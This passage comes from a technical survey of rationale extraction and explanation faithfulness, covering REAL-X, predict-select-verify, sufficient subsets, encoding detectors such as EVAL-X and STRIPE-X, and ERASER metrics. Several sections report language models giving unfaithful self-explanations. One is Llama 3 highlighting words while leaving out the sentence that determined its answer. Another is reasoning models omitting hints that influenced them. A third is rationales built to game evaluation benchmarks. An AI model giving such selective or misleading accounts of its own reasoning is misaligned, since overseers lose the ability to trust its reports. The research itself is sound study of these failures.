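Jethani and colleagues' remedy, REAL-X, trains its predictor on random masks, with a coin flip for every feature, so the choice of features carries no information about the label during training. The selector then has to find features from which this predictor can predict the label. On the simulated data, REAL-X selected the branching feature every time. Two radiologists ranked the highlights of four methods on 50 chest X-rays by whether they gave enough information to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X's average rank was 1.08 and L2X's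 was 3.57.

Training the predictor on random masks prevents codes, but it doesn't prevent a dominant selector. A predictor trained this way would treat "disappointed" as 60% likely to mean a negative review instead of 90%, which is still enough to return "negative". The selector could therefore still base its decision on "Iran" and pass "disappointed" to the predictor. Masking by coin flip also hides only about half the features, so the predictor is rarely trained on the very sparse selections that people want to read.

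In another reply, *D-Separation for Causal Self-Explanation* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2023) proposes a selector that looks for the causes of the label and not just words that go with it. In the paper's example, good brands make beers that both smell and taste good. If each link in this chain holds nine times in ten, praise for the taste predicts a positive smell rating 75.6% of the time, though the rating depends only on the comments about smell. Once we know those comments, knowing the taste doesn't help predict the rating. In a causal graph, the smell comments *d-separate* the taste from the rating, meaning that they block every path between the two.

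They prove that, if the label does not affect the text, a set of features contains all the label's direct causes exactly when it d-separates the remaining features from the label. Their selector therefore minimises

D(P(Y | X) ‖ P(Y | R)),

where Y is here the true label and D, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far the label's probabilities given the rationale differ from those given the full text. On smell ratings, with about 10% of the words selected, agreement with human highlights rose from 52.1 to 65.8 on the F1 scale, where 100 is a perfect match. When the researchers deliberately started the selector off with a code, the standard design scored 8.8 and theirs 63.1.

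The results are better than the theory behind them. The theorem applies to a fixed set of features, but a selector picks different words for each text, and its choice is itself informative. If that choice encodes the label, the predictor can learn to read the code, which also brings the divergence to zero. The method also looks for the causes of the *reviewer's* rating and checks them against words that people marked, so its success does not show what caused the model's output.

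*Breaking Free from MMI* (Liu, Deng and colleagues, 2025) describes its framework as explaining the link between texts and labels, not the output of a specific model. It also points out that rewarding accurate prediction gives incomplete rationales, because once the selector has found "The food is very delicious", adding "and I like it very much" hardly improves the prediction. Its method instead selects words that produce a large internal response in the network, measured by the length of the network's activation vector. This comes closer to testing what the network uses, but a large internal response need not change the output.

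### Before the prediction or after it

Zheng and colleagues agree with Jacovi and Goldberg that the problem is that the selector can determine the label undetected, but they disagree about the remedy. Jacovi and Goldberg say that select-then-predict can become "predict-select-predict" without any visible sign. They would openly select the words after the prediction and present them only as support for a decision already made. This also avoids a loss of accuracy. On AG News, Lei and colleagues' select-then-predict design made a third more errors than a comparable model that read the full text.

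Zheng and colleagues think the rationale should be selected before the prediction is made. They want the selector to gather evidence for every side, leave the decision to the predictor, and be simple enough for people to check that it does both. They object that Jacovi and Goldberg's method runs the model on masked text unlike its usual input, so the model's predictions may be arbitrary.

Their demand is reasonable but hard to meet. A neural selector that reads the whole text is about as difficult to understand as a neural classifier that does the same, so the original problem recurs in the selector. A simple rule, such as "keep every adjective and the last sentence", would satisfy them and would work for f, but few real tasks are that simple. Jacovi and Goldberg's order is easier to achieve because it guarantees less.

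Causing a prediction is not enough to make a rationale an explanation of it, whether the rationale was selected before or after the prediction. *Beyond Topological Self-Explainable GNNs* (2025) proposes that an explanation should at least give some information about the classifier beyond the label it predicted. The rationale "My" caused the prediction but does not meet this minimum. Someone who knows the code learns from it only that the classifier labeled the review positive, which she could already see.

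## Whether evidence that supports a prediction is a cause of it

Jacovi and Goldberg's answer to selectors that decide in secret, predict-select-verify, has three steps:

1. The classifier reads the full text x and returns a label, ŷ = f(x).
2. A selector chooses some of the words.
3. The classifier runs again with all the other words masked. The highlight passes if the label is still ŷ.

Jacovi and Goldberg's case for predict-select-verify depends on how readers interpret a highlight. Readers may take it as a summary that was made before the answer was known and that the model then used to decide. Or they may take it as evidence chosen after the decision to support it, from which the model would decide the same way. Jacovi and Goldberg argue that a select-then-predict model suggests the first interpretation but cannot guarantee that it is correct. Predict-select-verify suggests only the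 second, and its last step checks that the model would make the same decision from the highlight. Similarly, a judge who reads a whole file, rules, and then quotes one letter in support of the ruling does not mislead anyone, provided she doesn't say that the letter decided the case.

They openly concede that the highlight serves a prior decision "which is *not* caused by the highlighted text". Taken literally, this concedes too much, because the highlighted words were also in the full text and may well have caused the label. The procedure rules out that the label came from those words alone, but leaves open whether they had any influence on it.

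### An unread word that passes

The small classifier from earlier returns a if c = 1 and b if c = 0. For the input (1, 1, 1), which represents "My day was great and the movie was wonderful. That is it", it returns 1. The results for the possible highlights, with masked features set to 0, are as follows.

| Features kept | Masked input | Output | Passes? | Sufficient set? | Includes the difference-maker, a? |
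|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | (1, 0, 0) | 0 | no | no | yes |
| b | (0, 1, 0) | 1 | yes | no | no |
| c | (0, 0, 1) | 0 | no | no | no |
| a, b | (1, 1, 0) | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| a, c | (1, 0, 1) | 1 | yes | yes | yes |
| b, c | (0, 1, 1) | 0 | no | no | no |

"Great" (b) passes by itself even though it describes the reviewer's day, while "wonderful" (a) fails even though it is the only word whose change would have altered the prediction. The original run read c and a but never b. Masking c to 0 changed the last sentence to "reverse the adjectives", so the second run took the other branch and read b. A selector that looks for the shortest passing highlight will always return "great", and adding the true last sentence to that highlight makes it fail.

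Part of the problem is that 0 is a meaningful input to this classifier, as placeholders often are. But filling the masked features with random values doesn't fix the check. If each masked feature is equally likely to be 0 or 1, keeping only a preserves the prediction three-quarters of the time, as does keeping only b.

One could defend "great" as a backup cause, since it would have determined the label if the review had ended with the instruction to reverse. Beckers's definition counts b = 1 as an actual cause because it belongs to the minimal sufficient set {a, b}. But Beckers does not think that every part of a sufficient explanation is a cause. In one example, a short circuit starts a fire in an office, the sprinklers put it out, and the building survives. Given working sprinklers, the fire is sufficient for the survival but is not a cause of it, because the absence of a fire would have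 explained the survival better. This distinction between being part of a sufficient explanation and being a cause disappears when the inputs are independent, as a classifier's are, so the definition can't separate a classifier's backups from its operative causes.

A simpler reply is that passing the check doesn't even show that a feature is a backup. Suppose a different classifier returns 1 if a and c are both 1, or if b is the only feature equal to 1. At (1, 1, 1), its one minimal sufficient set is {a, c}. If only a or only c changes to 0, the output drops to 0 even though b is still 1, so b is not a cause on Beckers's definition either. But the highlight containing only b passes the check, because the masked input is (0, 1, 0) and the classifier returns 1 for it.

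### Support, sufficiency and difference-making

A rationale may be presented as *supporting evidence*, meaning that the classifier returns the same label when the rest of the input is masked, as a set of features sufficient for the label, or as the features that made a difference to it.

A sufficient set of features passes verification with any placeholder, so a rationale that fails is not sufficient. Passing doesn't prove sufficiency, though, because verification tries only one way to fill in the features the rationale leaves out. If there are n yes/no features and the rationale keeps k of them, there are 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ ways to fill in the rest.

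Difference-makers belong to every sufficient set. If a set left one out, we could change the label by changing that feature while holding the set fixed, so the set would not be sufficient. This is a special case of a relation that Huang and Marques-Silva (2022) use in *On Deciding Feature Membership in Explanations of SDD & Related Classifiers*. They call a minimal sufficient set an *abductive* explanation, which answers "why?". A *contrastive* explanation, which answers "why not?", is a minimal set of features that could change the prediction if they changed together. Every abductive explanation is a minimal set that contains at least one feature from each contrastive explanation, and vice versa. At (1, 1, 1) the contrastive explanations are {a} and {b, c}, and taking one feature from each gives the abductive explanations {a, b} and {a, c}.

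Their running example shows why it matters which claim a rationale makes. A recruiting program accepts an applicant who is

- young and from a top university, or
- from a top university and experienced, or
- experienced and male.

Ella is young and experienced, but she is a woman and did not attend a top university. The program rejects her. She would have got the job if she had either attended a top university or been a man. Her sex and her lack of a top university education are therefore both difference-makers. Together they form the only minimal sufficient set, so an employer who has to give a sufficient set must include her sex.

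If verification only checks that the program would reject an applicant based on the highlighted field alone, an employer can cite a field that may not have caused the rejection. Suppose the program treats every masked field as "no". When the only visible field says that an applicant did not attend a top university, the program rejects her, so that highlight passes. But the program also rejects a blank form, so passing doesn't show that the university field affected the decision.

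### Methods that look for sufficient subsets

Several selectors look for features that are sufficient for a prediction. *What made you do this?* (Carter, Mueller and colleagues, 2018) presents one called Sufficient Input Subsets. It repeatedly masks the feature whose loss lowers the classifier's confidence least, until all are masked. It then restores features in reverse order until the confidence is back above a chosen threshold, and the restored features form the first subset. The method sets these aside and repeats the search on the remaining features until they no longer support the decision. For one beer review with a positive aroma prediction, it found three separate subsets, each sufficient by itself.

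They replace masked features with average values because they think an average input should not lead to any noteworthy decision. When it does, as with Ella's blank form, their method gives no explanation, which is a sensible precaution. They also hold that we can attribute a decision "unequivocally" to the whole collection of subsets. On the small classifier, with 0 as the placeholder, the procedure returns {a, c} and {b}, however it breaks ties. The collection contains what the program read, but it also presents the unread word as a second piece of evidence, with nothing to distinguish the two.

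Bassan, Gur and Eliav (2025), in *Explain Yourself, Briefly! Self-Explaining Neural Networks with Concise Sufficient Reasons*, sort such methods by what they put in place of the masked features:

- *Baseline* sufficiency uses one fixed filling. Predict-select-verify and Sufficient Input Subsets test this.
- *Probabilistic* sufficiency requires the label to survive with probability at least 1 − δ when the filling is random. Anchors, a widely used method from 2018 that explains a prediction by an if-then rule, belongs here.
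- *Robust* sufficiency requires the label to survive every filling within some range, often a small neighbourhood of the original values.

If the range covers all possible values, a minimal robust set is an abductive explanation. Researchers compute these by logical reasoning about the classifier, which gives a guarantee that sampling cannot. But the guarantee concerns the function from inputs to labels, not the steps the program takes to compute it. *On Tackling Explanation Redundancy in Decision Trees* (2022) includes a small tree that predicts whether someone will read an online post. It returns "skips" for long posts. For short ones, it returns "reads" if the thread is new, and otherwise only if the author is known. Given a short post by a known author in a thread that isn't new, the tree tests all three features. But the only abductive explanation is the length and the author, because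 the tree returns "reads" for any short post by a known author, whether or not the thread is new.

So in this example, the program read a feature that no minimal sufficient set contains. In the small classifier, by contrast, {a, b} contains a feature the program did not read. Even a logically perfect sufficient set is therefore not a record of which features the program read.

Finding the smallest sufficient set is also hard. Bassan and colleagues prove that for neural networks the baseline version of the task is NP-complete, which means that no known method is always fast. They also prove that, under standard assumptions, the task is harder still for robust sets. Even approximating the smallest size is intractable in general. Post-hoc methods therefore have to use shortcuts such as masking one feature at a time.

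Their alternative is to train the classifier to supply the set itself. The network returns a label and a score for each feature, and the features that score above a threshold form the rationale. The network then runs a second time with the others masked, and training minimises

prediction loss + λ × faithfulness loss + ξ × size of the rationale,

where the faithfulness loss is high if the second run disagrees with the first. Bassan and colleagues obtained small subsets much faster than post-hoc search did, at comparable accuracy. Training also accustoms the network to masked inputs, so its answers on them mean more. However, "faithfulness" here is just the tendency of the subset to preserve the label. A network could do well on it and still have reached its first answer from other features.

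### Many subsets can pass

Jacovi and Goldberg acknowledge that many highlights of the same text may pass verification. Some are useless, such as the single word "nice" from the book-holder review.

In *One Explanation is Not Enough*, Shitole, Li and colleagues (2020) divided each of 50,000 photographs into 49 patches and searched for minimal groups of patches that gave an image classifier at least 90% of its confidence in the full picture. For about 80% of the images, ten patches or fewer were enough. Two of their tables give different counts of these groups. For the widest search, one reports an average of 1.87 groups per image with no patch in common, and two as the most common number. The other reports only one group for 79% of images. Even by the lower count, 18% of the images had two or more separate regions that each met the 90% threshold.

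A single highlight does not show this. Shitole and colleagues drew graphs of several sufficient regions for each picture, which also showed how confidence fell as patches were removed. They then asked people which of two partly covered pictures the network would classify more confidently. *From Heatmaps to Structural Explanations of Image Classifiers* (2021), by the developers of these graphs, reports that the graphs raised accuracy from 57% to 86%. Ordinary heat maps did no better than no explanation. This is good evidence for showing alternatives, but the graphs display how the network responds to covered pictures, which is what people were asked to predict. The task did not test whether people understood why the network labelled the full picture as it did.

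Evidence that supports a prediction may not make sense to people. Carter, Jain and colleagues (2020), in *Overinterpretation reveals image classification model pathologies*, kept 5% of the pixels in small photographs of ten kinds of object. Networks classified these remnants as accurately as the full images, and with slightly more confidence, though people could see nothing meaningful in them. One network classified 94.8% of its own remnants correctly, while a second network of the same design, trained from a different random start, classified 25.8% of them correctly.

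That last comparison shows that the pixels are informative about this particular network, not just good evidence in general, but it doesn't show that the network relied on them when it was given the whole image.

To choose among passing highlights, Jacovi and Goldberg let the reader name a label she expected instead and mark the words she thinks support it. If the classifier predicts her label from those words alone, a search finds the fewest extra words that restore the original prediction. In one of their examples, the classifier labeled a business story about faulty Siemens phones "science and technology". Given the body without the headline, it returned "business". Adding any one of the headline words "Siemens", "Cell" or "Users" switched it back.

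This is an improvement, because the extra word affects the prediction when most of the headline is missing. But any one of three words in the headline was enough for the prediction, so deleting "Siemens" from the complete story might well change nothing.

### The probability of necessity and sufficiency

Another way to strengthen the claim is to require that the selected words be necessary as well as sufficient. Pearl's *probability of necessity and sufficiency* is the probability that an outcome would occur with some factor and would not occur without it. Zhang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Trustworthy Explanation*, adapt this to rationales by treating the choice of words as the factor. They hold the text x fixed and write Y for the label. For a selected word j, with the rest of the selection z unchanged, they define

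CPNSⱼ = P(Y = y if j is selected, and Y ≠ y if j is left out | X = x).

The difficulty is that a word is either selected or not, so nobody observes both halves in the same case. Two assumptions help. *Consistency* means that when the selection happens to be z, the label is the one that setting the selection to z would produce. *Ignorability* means that, given the text, nothing hidden influences both the selection and the label. Zhang and colleagues prove that CPNSⱼ is then at least

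max(0, P(Y = y | j selected, x) − P(Y = y | j left out, x)),

with the other selected words the same in both terms.

If the label is y in 90% of cases with the word and 60% without it, the word must cause the label to be y in at least 30% of cases. The figure could be as high as 40% if the word also prevents y in some other cases. Assuming *monotonicity*, which means that the word never prevents y, makes the figure exactly 30%, but Zhang and colleagues avoid relying on this assumption because it may fail during training.

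They add the bound to the training objective of a select-then-predict model, as a reward for selecting words that make a difference. On comments about the aroma of beers, the model's selections agreed with human highlights with an F1 score of 39.0, compared with 30.1 without the reward. They also added a comma or full stop to the start of each review, choosing the mark so that it matched the label 80% of the time. In the aroma test, the model selected 97.6% of the added marks without the reward and 37.9% with it.

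It is less clear whether the selected words are causes of the person's label or of the model's prediction. Zhang and colleagues motivate their model with a person who rates a beer review by first marking the important passages and then judging from those alone. Here Y is the person's label. Nobody recorded what she would have decided with one word unmarked, so the probabilities come from running the trained predictor with and without that word. The result therefore measures how removing a word from the selection changes the prediction. Treating this as the effect on her label requires assuming that the predictor responds as she would. Agreement with human highlights is some evidence for that assumption, but not evidence about which words the predictor used.

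For a select-then-predict model, CPNSⱼ at least concerns a real influence, because the predictor receives only the selected words. Under post-hoc selection, the prediction is made before the rationale is chosen, so leaving a word out of the rationale never changes the prediction, and CPNSⱼ is 0 for every word.

One can redefine Y as the output on the masked text, but the old problem returns. On the small classifier at (1, 1, 1), keeping only b gives 1 and dropping it gives 0, so b gets the highest possible score even though the classifier doesn't read it. The pair {a, c} also gets the highest score. The pair {a, b} is a sufficient set but scores 0 overall. Zhang and colleagues multiply the words' scores together, and a scores 0 because b alone preserves the output when a is dropped.

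### Disputes, recourse and debugging

How much this matters depends on what someone wants an explanation for. A person who disputes a decision needs to know what it depended on, and European Union law supports her. In the Court of Justice case *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, C-203/22), a mobile phone company had refused a woman, CK, a contract costing €10 a month after an automated assessment by Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy. Yet according to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information Dun & Bradstreet gave her suggested that her credit standing was very good.

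The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, entitles people subject to such automated decisions to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court held that this means an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied", in a form that lets the person understand which of her data the system used. The purpose is to let her contest the decision. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step is enough, because neither is concise and intelligible. A firm that claims trade secrecy must show the material to the authority or court, which weighs both sides' interests.

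The Court did not discuss highlights, but a highlight that has only passed verification probably falls short of its standard. Such a highlight shows what the system does with a masked copy of Ella's file, while "actually applied" refers to the run that produced the decision. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell someone how far a variation in their data would have led to a different result. That is a claim about difference-makers, or about features that would make a difference together. Ella would have learned from it that a man with her record would have got the job.

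Even so, an explanation can meet one of the Court's two demands without meeting the other. At (1, 1, 1), changing a is the only single change that would have altered the small classifier's output, but the program also used c. Someone who wants to object to the use of c would not learn of it from a list of such changes.

*Recourse*, meaning advice on how to get a different result next time, needs more than facts about the classifier. Beckers imagines that everyone with savings above a million rents a safety deposit box at the bank, and that a loan classifier learns to approve anyone who has a box. "Has a box" is then a sufficient set for the classifier's output, but advising someone to rent a box would be absurd, because the real loan decision depends on income and savings.

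A correct explanation can also mislead if it omits what has to stay the same. One applicant earns 50,000, starts with a deposit of 25,000, and adds 30% of her income to it. The bank tells her that these figures are enough. She thinks she has money to spare and spends 20,000 of her savings, and the bank turns her down. Beckers proposes that the explanation state which other quantities she must not change.

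Supporting evidence is most useful in debugging. Carter and colleagues, in their work on overinterpretation, cite a skin cancer classifier that had learned to rely on rulers, which dermatologists tend to place beside lesions they already suspect. If such a classifier predicts cancer from the pixels of a ruler alone, the developer has found a defect, whether or not the ruler affected its prediction for a particular patient. To find out whether it did, she has to change only the ruler in that patient's image.

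## When the choice of words reveals more than the words themselves

Anyone who sees a highlighted word also learns that the selector chose it over the others. Puli and colleagues give an extreme example. A program distinguishes bacterial pneumonia from a common cold, and its selector has access to the patient's whole record, including symptoms and lab results. The selector highlights the patient's height if the record makes pneumonia likely, and hair colour otherwise. Neither fact is evidence of pneumonia, but anyone who learns the pattern can predict the diagnosis from the highlights as accurately as the whole record allows.

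In *encoding*, the choice of features carries information about the label that the values of those features do not. Trojan explanations do this, and so does L2X when it uses a single pixel to signal a digit. Puli and colleagues wanted a definition that would also cover cases where the highlighted words look sensible.

### Encoding as a conditional dependence

Let v be a set of features and x_v their values in the input. Let E_v be 1 if the selector chooses exactly the set v, and 0 otherwise. From a rationale, a reader learns both that x_v = u, for some values u, and that E_v = 1. The selector encodes if, for rationales that occur with some positive probability, the label Y still depends on E_v when the values are given:

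P(Y | x_v = u, E_v = 1) ≠ P(Y | x_v = u, E_v = 0).

The values must also not determine whether the selector would choose v, or the right-hand side would be undefined. A height of 180 cm meets this condition and gives no information about pneumonia, but the selector's choice to show height gives a great deal.

Y can be the true label or the classifier's output. A post-hoc selector receives both the input and the output, but a deterministic classifier's output is a function of the input, so the definition still applies.

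In Puli and colleagues' noisy version of the small classifier f, the label matches the feature that c points to nine times in ten, and each feature is 0 or 1 with equal probability. Their selector shows that feature, a when c = 1 and b when c = 0, and never shows c. Suppose that a = 1. Half the time c is 1, and the label is then 1 with probability 0.9. The other half of the time the label follows b, so it is 1 with probability 0.5. This gives

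P(Y = 1 | a = 1) = ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.70
P(Y = 1 | a = 1, selector chose a) = 0.90
P(Y = 1 | a = 1, selector chose b) = 0.50.

The extra 0.20 comes from c. The choice of a reveals that c = 1, although the rationale does not contain c. The value of c determines which adjective matters, but it does not predict the label on its own, since the label is 1 half the time either way.

The result can confuse someone who sees only the highlights. In the version without noise, "My day was great and the movie was dreadful. That is it" gets the highlight "dreadful" and a negative label. If the ending changes to "Reverse the adjectives", the highlight moves to "great" and the label becomes positive. Both reviews contain the same two adjectives, and neither highlight includes the ending that caused the switch.

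### Why encoding matters after the prediction

In a select-then-predict model, encoding lets the predictor learn the label from the selector. Under post-hoc selection no predictor reads the rationale, but encoding is still a problem because the rationale leaves out c, which influenced both the prediction and the selection.

The classifier f returns 1 for the review "My day was awful and the movie was wonderful. That is it." Replacing "wonderful" with "dreadful" would change the output to 0, and so would ending the review with "Reverse the adjectives". Both a and c are therefore difference-makers. The selector that swaps each adjective for its opposite and reruns f highlights only "wonderful", because it never tries a different ending. The highlighted word is one cause, but a reader could easily conclude that the last sentence had no influence.

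For a deterministic classifier, encoding always involves an omission of this kind. If the output still depends on E_v when the selected values are given, those values do not determine the output, so at least one feature outside the rationale can change it. A selector that always returns a sufficient set therefore never encodes.

Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps (2026), in *Hide&Seek*, call features like c *switch features*. In their example, a café's profit depends on sales of coffee and hot chocolate on days below 20°C, and on sales of coffee, iced coffee and iced tea on warmer days. Temperature matters every day, but when a selector and predictor train together, the selector can learn to leave it out on warm days. The predictor learns that a placeholder of 0 in the temperature field means "warm".

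Their remedy is to fill the hidden fields with values drawn at random from the data, so that a hidden temperature looks like an ordinary one. This makes it much harder for the predictor to distinguish genuine fields from replaced ones, and the leak disappeared in their experiments. But a strict limit on length could still cause the omission. If the selector for f can keep only one feature, it does better by keeping a or b according to c than by always keeping the same one, even when the predictor can't distinguish which value is genuine.

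### Weak and strong detectors

Jethani and colleagues proposed EVAL-X to check for encoding. They train a separate evaluator on random masks, as they do REAL-X's predictor, so it can learn P(Y | x_v) for any set v but not a selector's code. The version that Puli and colleagues analyse scores a selector by the average log probability that the evaluator gives the label from the rationale's values. Scores are at most 0, and higher is better.

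Puli and colleagues distinguish two standards for such a score. A *weak* detector never gives its highest possible score to a selector that encodes. A *strong* detector scores every selector that does not encode higher than any selector that does.

EVAL-X is a weak detector. To reach the highest score, the selected values must predict the label as well as the whole input does, which leaves nothing for the choice of features to add. It is not a strong detector, however. In the noisy example, showing the adjective that c points to scores

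0.9 × log 0.7 + 0.1 × log 0.3 ≈ −0.44,

while always showing a, which does not encode, scores only −0.61. Adding c to the pointed-to adjective would raise the score to −0.33. But when the limit is one feature, an encoding rationale gets the best score available.

This is a practical problem because people usually want short rationales. It affects even REAL-X, which found the branching feature every time when it had no limit on rationale length. When Puli and colleagues limited it to one feature, it behaved like the encoding selector on at least 80% of simulated inputs.

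Two other scores fail even the weak standard, because they test what remains after the rationale is removed. ROAR ("remove and retrain") masks the selected features, trains a new model on the rest and gives the selector a high score if that model predicts badly. Puli and colleagues use the name FRESH for a similar score that deletes the features instead of masking them. (The FRESH described earlier trains a classifier on the rationale itself.) If c = 1 and the selector removes a, then b and c remain. The label does not depend on b when c = 1, and c alone predicts nothing, so the new model can only guess. The encoding selector therefore gets a perfect score, although c, the feature it conceals, is still in the remainder.

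STRIPE-X, Puli and colleagues' own score, subtracts a penalty for encoding:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × φ,

where φ is the average mutual information between Y and E_v given the selected values. Mutual information measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another, and φ is zero exactly when the selector does not encode. In the noisy example φ is about 0.10. With α = 20, the value that they use throughout, the scores are:

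| Rationale | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
|---|---|---|---|
| The adjective c points to, and c | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| The adjective c points to | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| Always a | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| Always c | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

The last figure, log 0.5, is the score from guessing when both labels are equally common. A selector that doesn't encode can't score below it, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. Puli and colleagues prove that any encoding selector will score below this threshold if α is large enough. The α required depends on how much the selector encodes, so one that encodes only slightly can still pass when α is fixed at 20. The test is also harder to apply to real data, because trained models have to estimate both parts of the score.

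### Cats, dogs and Llama 3

Puli and colleagues tested the scores on images they built from four patches, with colours on the left and photographs of cats or dogs on the right. The label is the animal in the top photograph if the upper colour patch is blue, and the animal in the bottom photograph if it is red. Higher is better for all three scores.

| Selector shows | Encodes? | ROAR | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
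|---|---|---|---|---|
| The colour and the photograph it points to | no | 0.69 | −0.34 | −0.38 |
| Always the bottom photograph | no | 0.59 | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| The upper or lower colour patch, depending on the label | yes | 0.51 | −0.69 | −5.95 |
| The patch that best fits the label | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −1.30 |
| The photograph the colour points to | yes | 0.69 | −0.41 | −0.87 |

ROAR rates two of the encoding selectors as highly as the best selector. EVAL-X ranks the same two above a non-encoding selector, and only STRIPE-X ranks all the selectors correctly. In every image, REAL-X, limited to one patch, selected the photograph that the colour indicated.

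The result for that photograph is closer than it should be. If the networks recognised the animals perfectly, φ would be about 0.22 and the penalty about 4.3, but the reported scores imply a penalty of only 0.46. Imperfect recognition would explain some of the difference, but the estimate probably missed much of the encoding and might have missed a subtler code entirely.

Their test of a language model, published in 2024, used Llama 3. They generated 10,000 of the reviews about a day and a movie, each ending in either "that is it" or "oh wait, reverse the adjectives". Llama had to give the sentiment about the movie and then select the words it based that answer on. For the review with a "resplendent" day and a "hollow" movie, it selected only "hollow" when the review had the plain ending and only "resplendent" when the ending reversed the adjectives. For over 70% of the reviews, it selected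 the adjective that described the movie and left out the final sentence, which determined which adjective that was.

Puli and colleagues computed the STRIPE-X score on the five most common selections, which covered 8,136 of the reviews. EVAL-X was −0.497 and φ was 0.114, so STRIPE-X was −0.497 − 20 × 0.114 ≈ −2.78, far below the threshold of −0.69.

The prompt said "Include all the words that you looked at." But it also said to use "as few words as possible", and Llama may have dropped the sentence to follow that instruction. So the experiment shows that Llama's rationales encoded, but not that Llama was unable to give a complete one. A fairer prompt would have left out the request for brevity.

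Llama 3 is now an old model, and the closest tests of newer models measure other things. Tapwal and colleagues describe work in which reasoning models, much like Llama, often failed to mention hints that had clearly influenced their answers. Teofili, Firmani and colleagues (2026), in *Can we trust LLM Self-Explanations for Entity Resolution?*, asked three language models whether two database records described the same item, such as a camera. The models also had to score each field's importance and propose a change that would reverse the answer. Their explanations were often unstable and agreed poorly with evidence from changed records. When asked how they had arrived at their scores, the models gave largely inconsistent accounts.

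*A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) argues that language models' explanations of themselves help predict what the models will do. This is compatible with encoding. Someone who sees "hollow" highlighted can correctly predict that a kinder adjective would have changed the label without knowing how the last sentence affected it.

Researchers also disagree about how to test such explanations. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that removing words from the input and comparing the model's new answer with the old one is an unsuitable test for explanations that a model gives of itself. STRIPE-X avoids part of this objection because it never runs Llama on masked text and instead makes its estimates with fine-tuned copies of GPT-2, a much older model.

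### Beating EVAL-X with word counts

A rationale can also do well on EVAL-X if its selector uses nothing from the classifier except the label it returned. Hsia, Pruthi and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks*, built such a selector for film reviews. For every token in the training data, they divided its frequency in reviews with the predicted label by its frequency in reviews with the other label. The selector then returned the k tokens in the review with the highest ratios.

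The classifier's accuracy was 92.5%. The evaluator, given only these rationales, was 61.5% accurate with one token, 83.7% with ten, 89.4% with twenty and 92.4% with a hundred. Hsia and colleagues counted a drop of more than 10% as detection, so the ten-token rationales passed, but by less than the variation between evaluators, which was about five points. The twenty-token rationales passed more clearly.

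Like the selector with the list of favourable adjectives, this one would return the same words for any two classifiers that gave the review the same label. The evaluator does well on these words because many of them are evidence of the label. But in "My day was terrible, but the movie was not great", an example adapted from Puli and colleagues, a selector can use "not great" to determine that the verdict is negative. It can then highlight "terrible" because that word goes with negative reviews more often, even though here it describes the reviewer's day.

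A second method gets around EVAL-X more directly. Anyone with access to the evaluator can search for a single token from which it predicts the label and use that token as the rationale. The evaluator's accuracy then exactly matches the classifier's. Without access to the evaluator, Hsia and colleagues trained four models to imitate it and combined their votes, and the resulting rationales passed at lengths of 50 tokens or more.

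Puli and colleagues answer that part of the problem is measuring accuracy. In their noisy example, the best guess after seeing a = 1 is that the label is 1, whether the probability of that label is 0.70 or 0.90. A predictor can therefore reach 90% accuracy with the encoding rationale, the same as with the complete one. Accuracy is not even a weak detector, and neither is AUROC, the other measure that Hsia and colleagues used. The logarithmic score does separate the two rationales, at −0.44 for the encoding one and −0.33 for the complete one, and STRIPE-X separates them further.

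This answer holds when the evaluator has the true probabilities, as the proofs assume. Puli and colleagues themselves construct a case where the evaluator is wrongly certain that one meaningless feature indicates label 1 and another indicates label 0. A selector that shows whichever feature matches the label gets a perfect score, even on the logarithmic version. Searching for tokens that push a particular evaluator toward a label is a good way to find such errors.

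*Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce* (2026) also checks whether its score depends on the explanations. It builds a predictor from each explanation, then scrambles the explanation's values and scores the result again. The scrambled versions did worse than always guessing the model's average output. This check is worth running, but it would not detect a rationale that encodes the label through the choice of words. Scrambling Hsia and colleagues' rationales would presumably lower their scores too, because the rationales do contain information about the label, even if it comes from which words were selected rather than from their meaning.

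### Non-encoding rationales that cite no cause

Suppose the pneumonia program's selector always showed the patient's hair colour. E_v would then always be 1, and a constant cannot carry information about the label, so a constant selection never encodes, whatever it selects. Hair colour causes none of the program's diagnoses, yet STRIPE-X with a large enough α would rank this selector above one that always shows the adjective f used. Strong detection requires that ranking because it places every non-encoding rationale above every encoding one.

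Conversely, a selector that shows every difference-maker and nothing else can still encode. For f at (1, 1, 1), the only difference-maker is a, so the selector shows a alone. It shows more or different features at the other three inputs with a = 1. The label is 1 at (1, 1, 1) and at two of those three. So, given a = 1, the probability of label 1 is 1 if the selector shows a alone and 2/3 if it shows anything else. The rationale at (1, 1, 1) correctly identifies which single changes would have altered the output, but it encodes because that answer depends on features the rationale doesn't show.

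Encoding therefore concerns whether a rationale's values are enough to account for the label. For a deterministic classifier, encoding shows that something outside the rationale matters. But a rationale with the highest possible STRIPE-X score may still not be causal. In Janzing and colleagues' example, the classifier ignores its second input, which always agrees with the first. A selector that always shows the second input never encodes, and the value it shows predicts the output perfectly. Both EVAL-X and STRIPE-X therefore give the top score of 0 to a rationale that has no effect on the output.

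## Whether deleting words counts as an intervention

Testing whether a feature affects a classifier's output or merely predicts it requires changing the feature and running the classifier again. For text, this usually means deleting words.

### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, collected seven sets of labelled texts with rationales marked by people, and proposed two scores for a model's own rationales. If m(x) is the probability that the classifier gives its predicted label on the full text x, and r is the rationale, then

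comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)
sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

A good rationale has high comprehensiveness, meaning the classifier's confidence drops a lot when those words are deleted, and low sufficiency, meaning it drops little when only those words are kept. Suppose a classifier is 70% confident that "I like this movie. The acting is great" is positive. If its confidence is 40% without the rationale and 60% with only the rationale, comprehensiveness is 0.3 and sufficiency is 0.1.

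For methods that score every word instead of choosing a set, DeYoung and colleagues delete the top 1%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of words in turn and average the results. On film reviews, rationales from LIME had a comprehensiveness of 0.187, compared with 0.058 for randomly chosen words.

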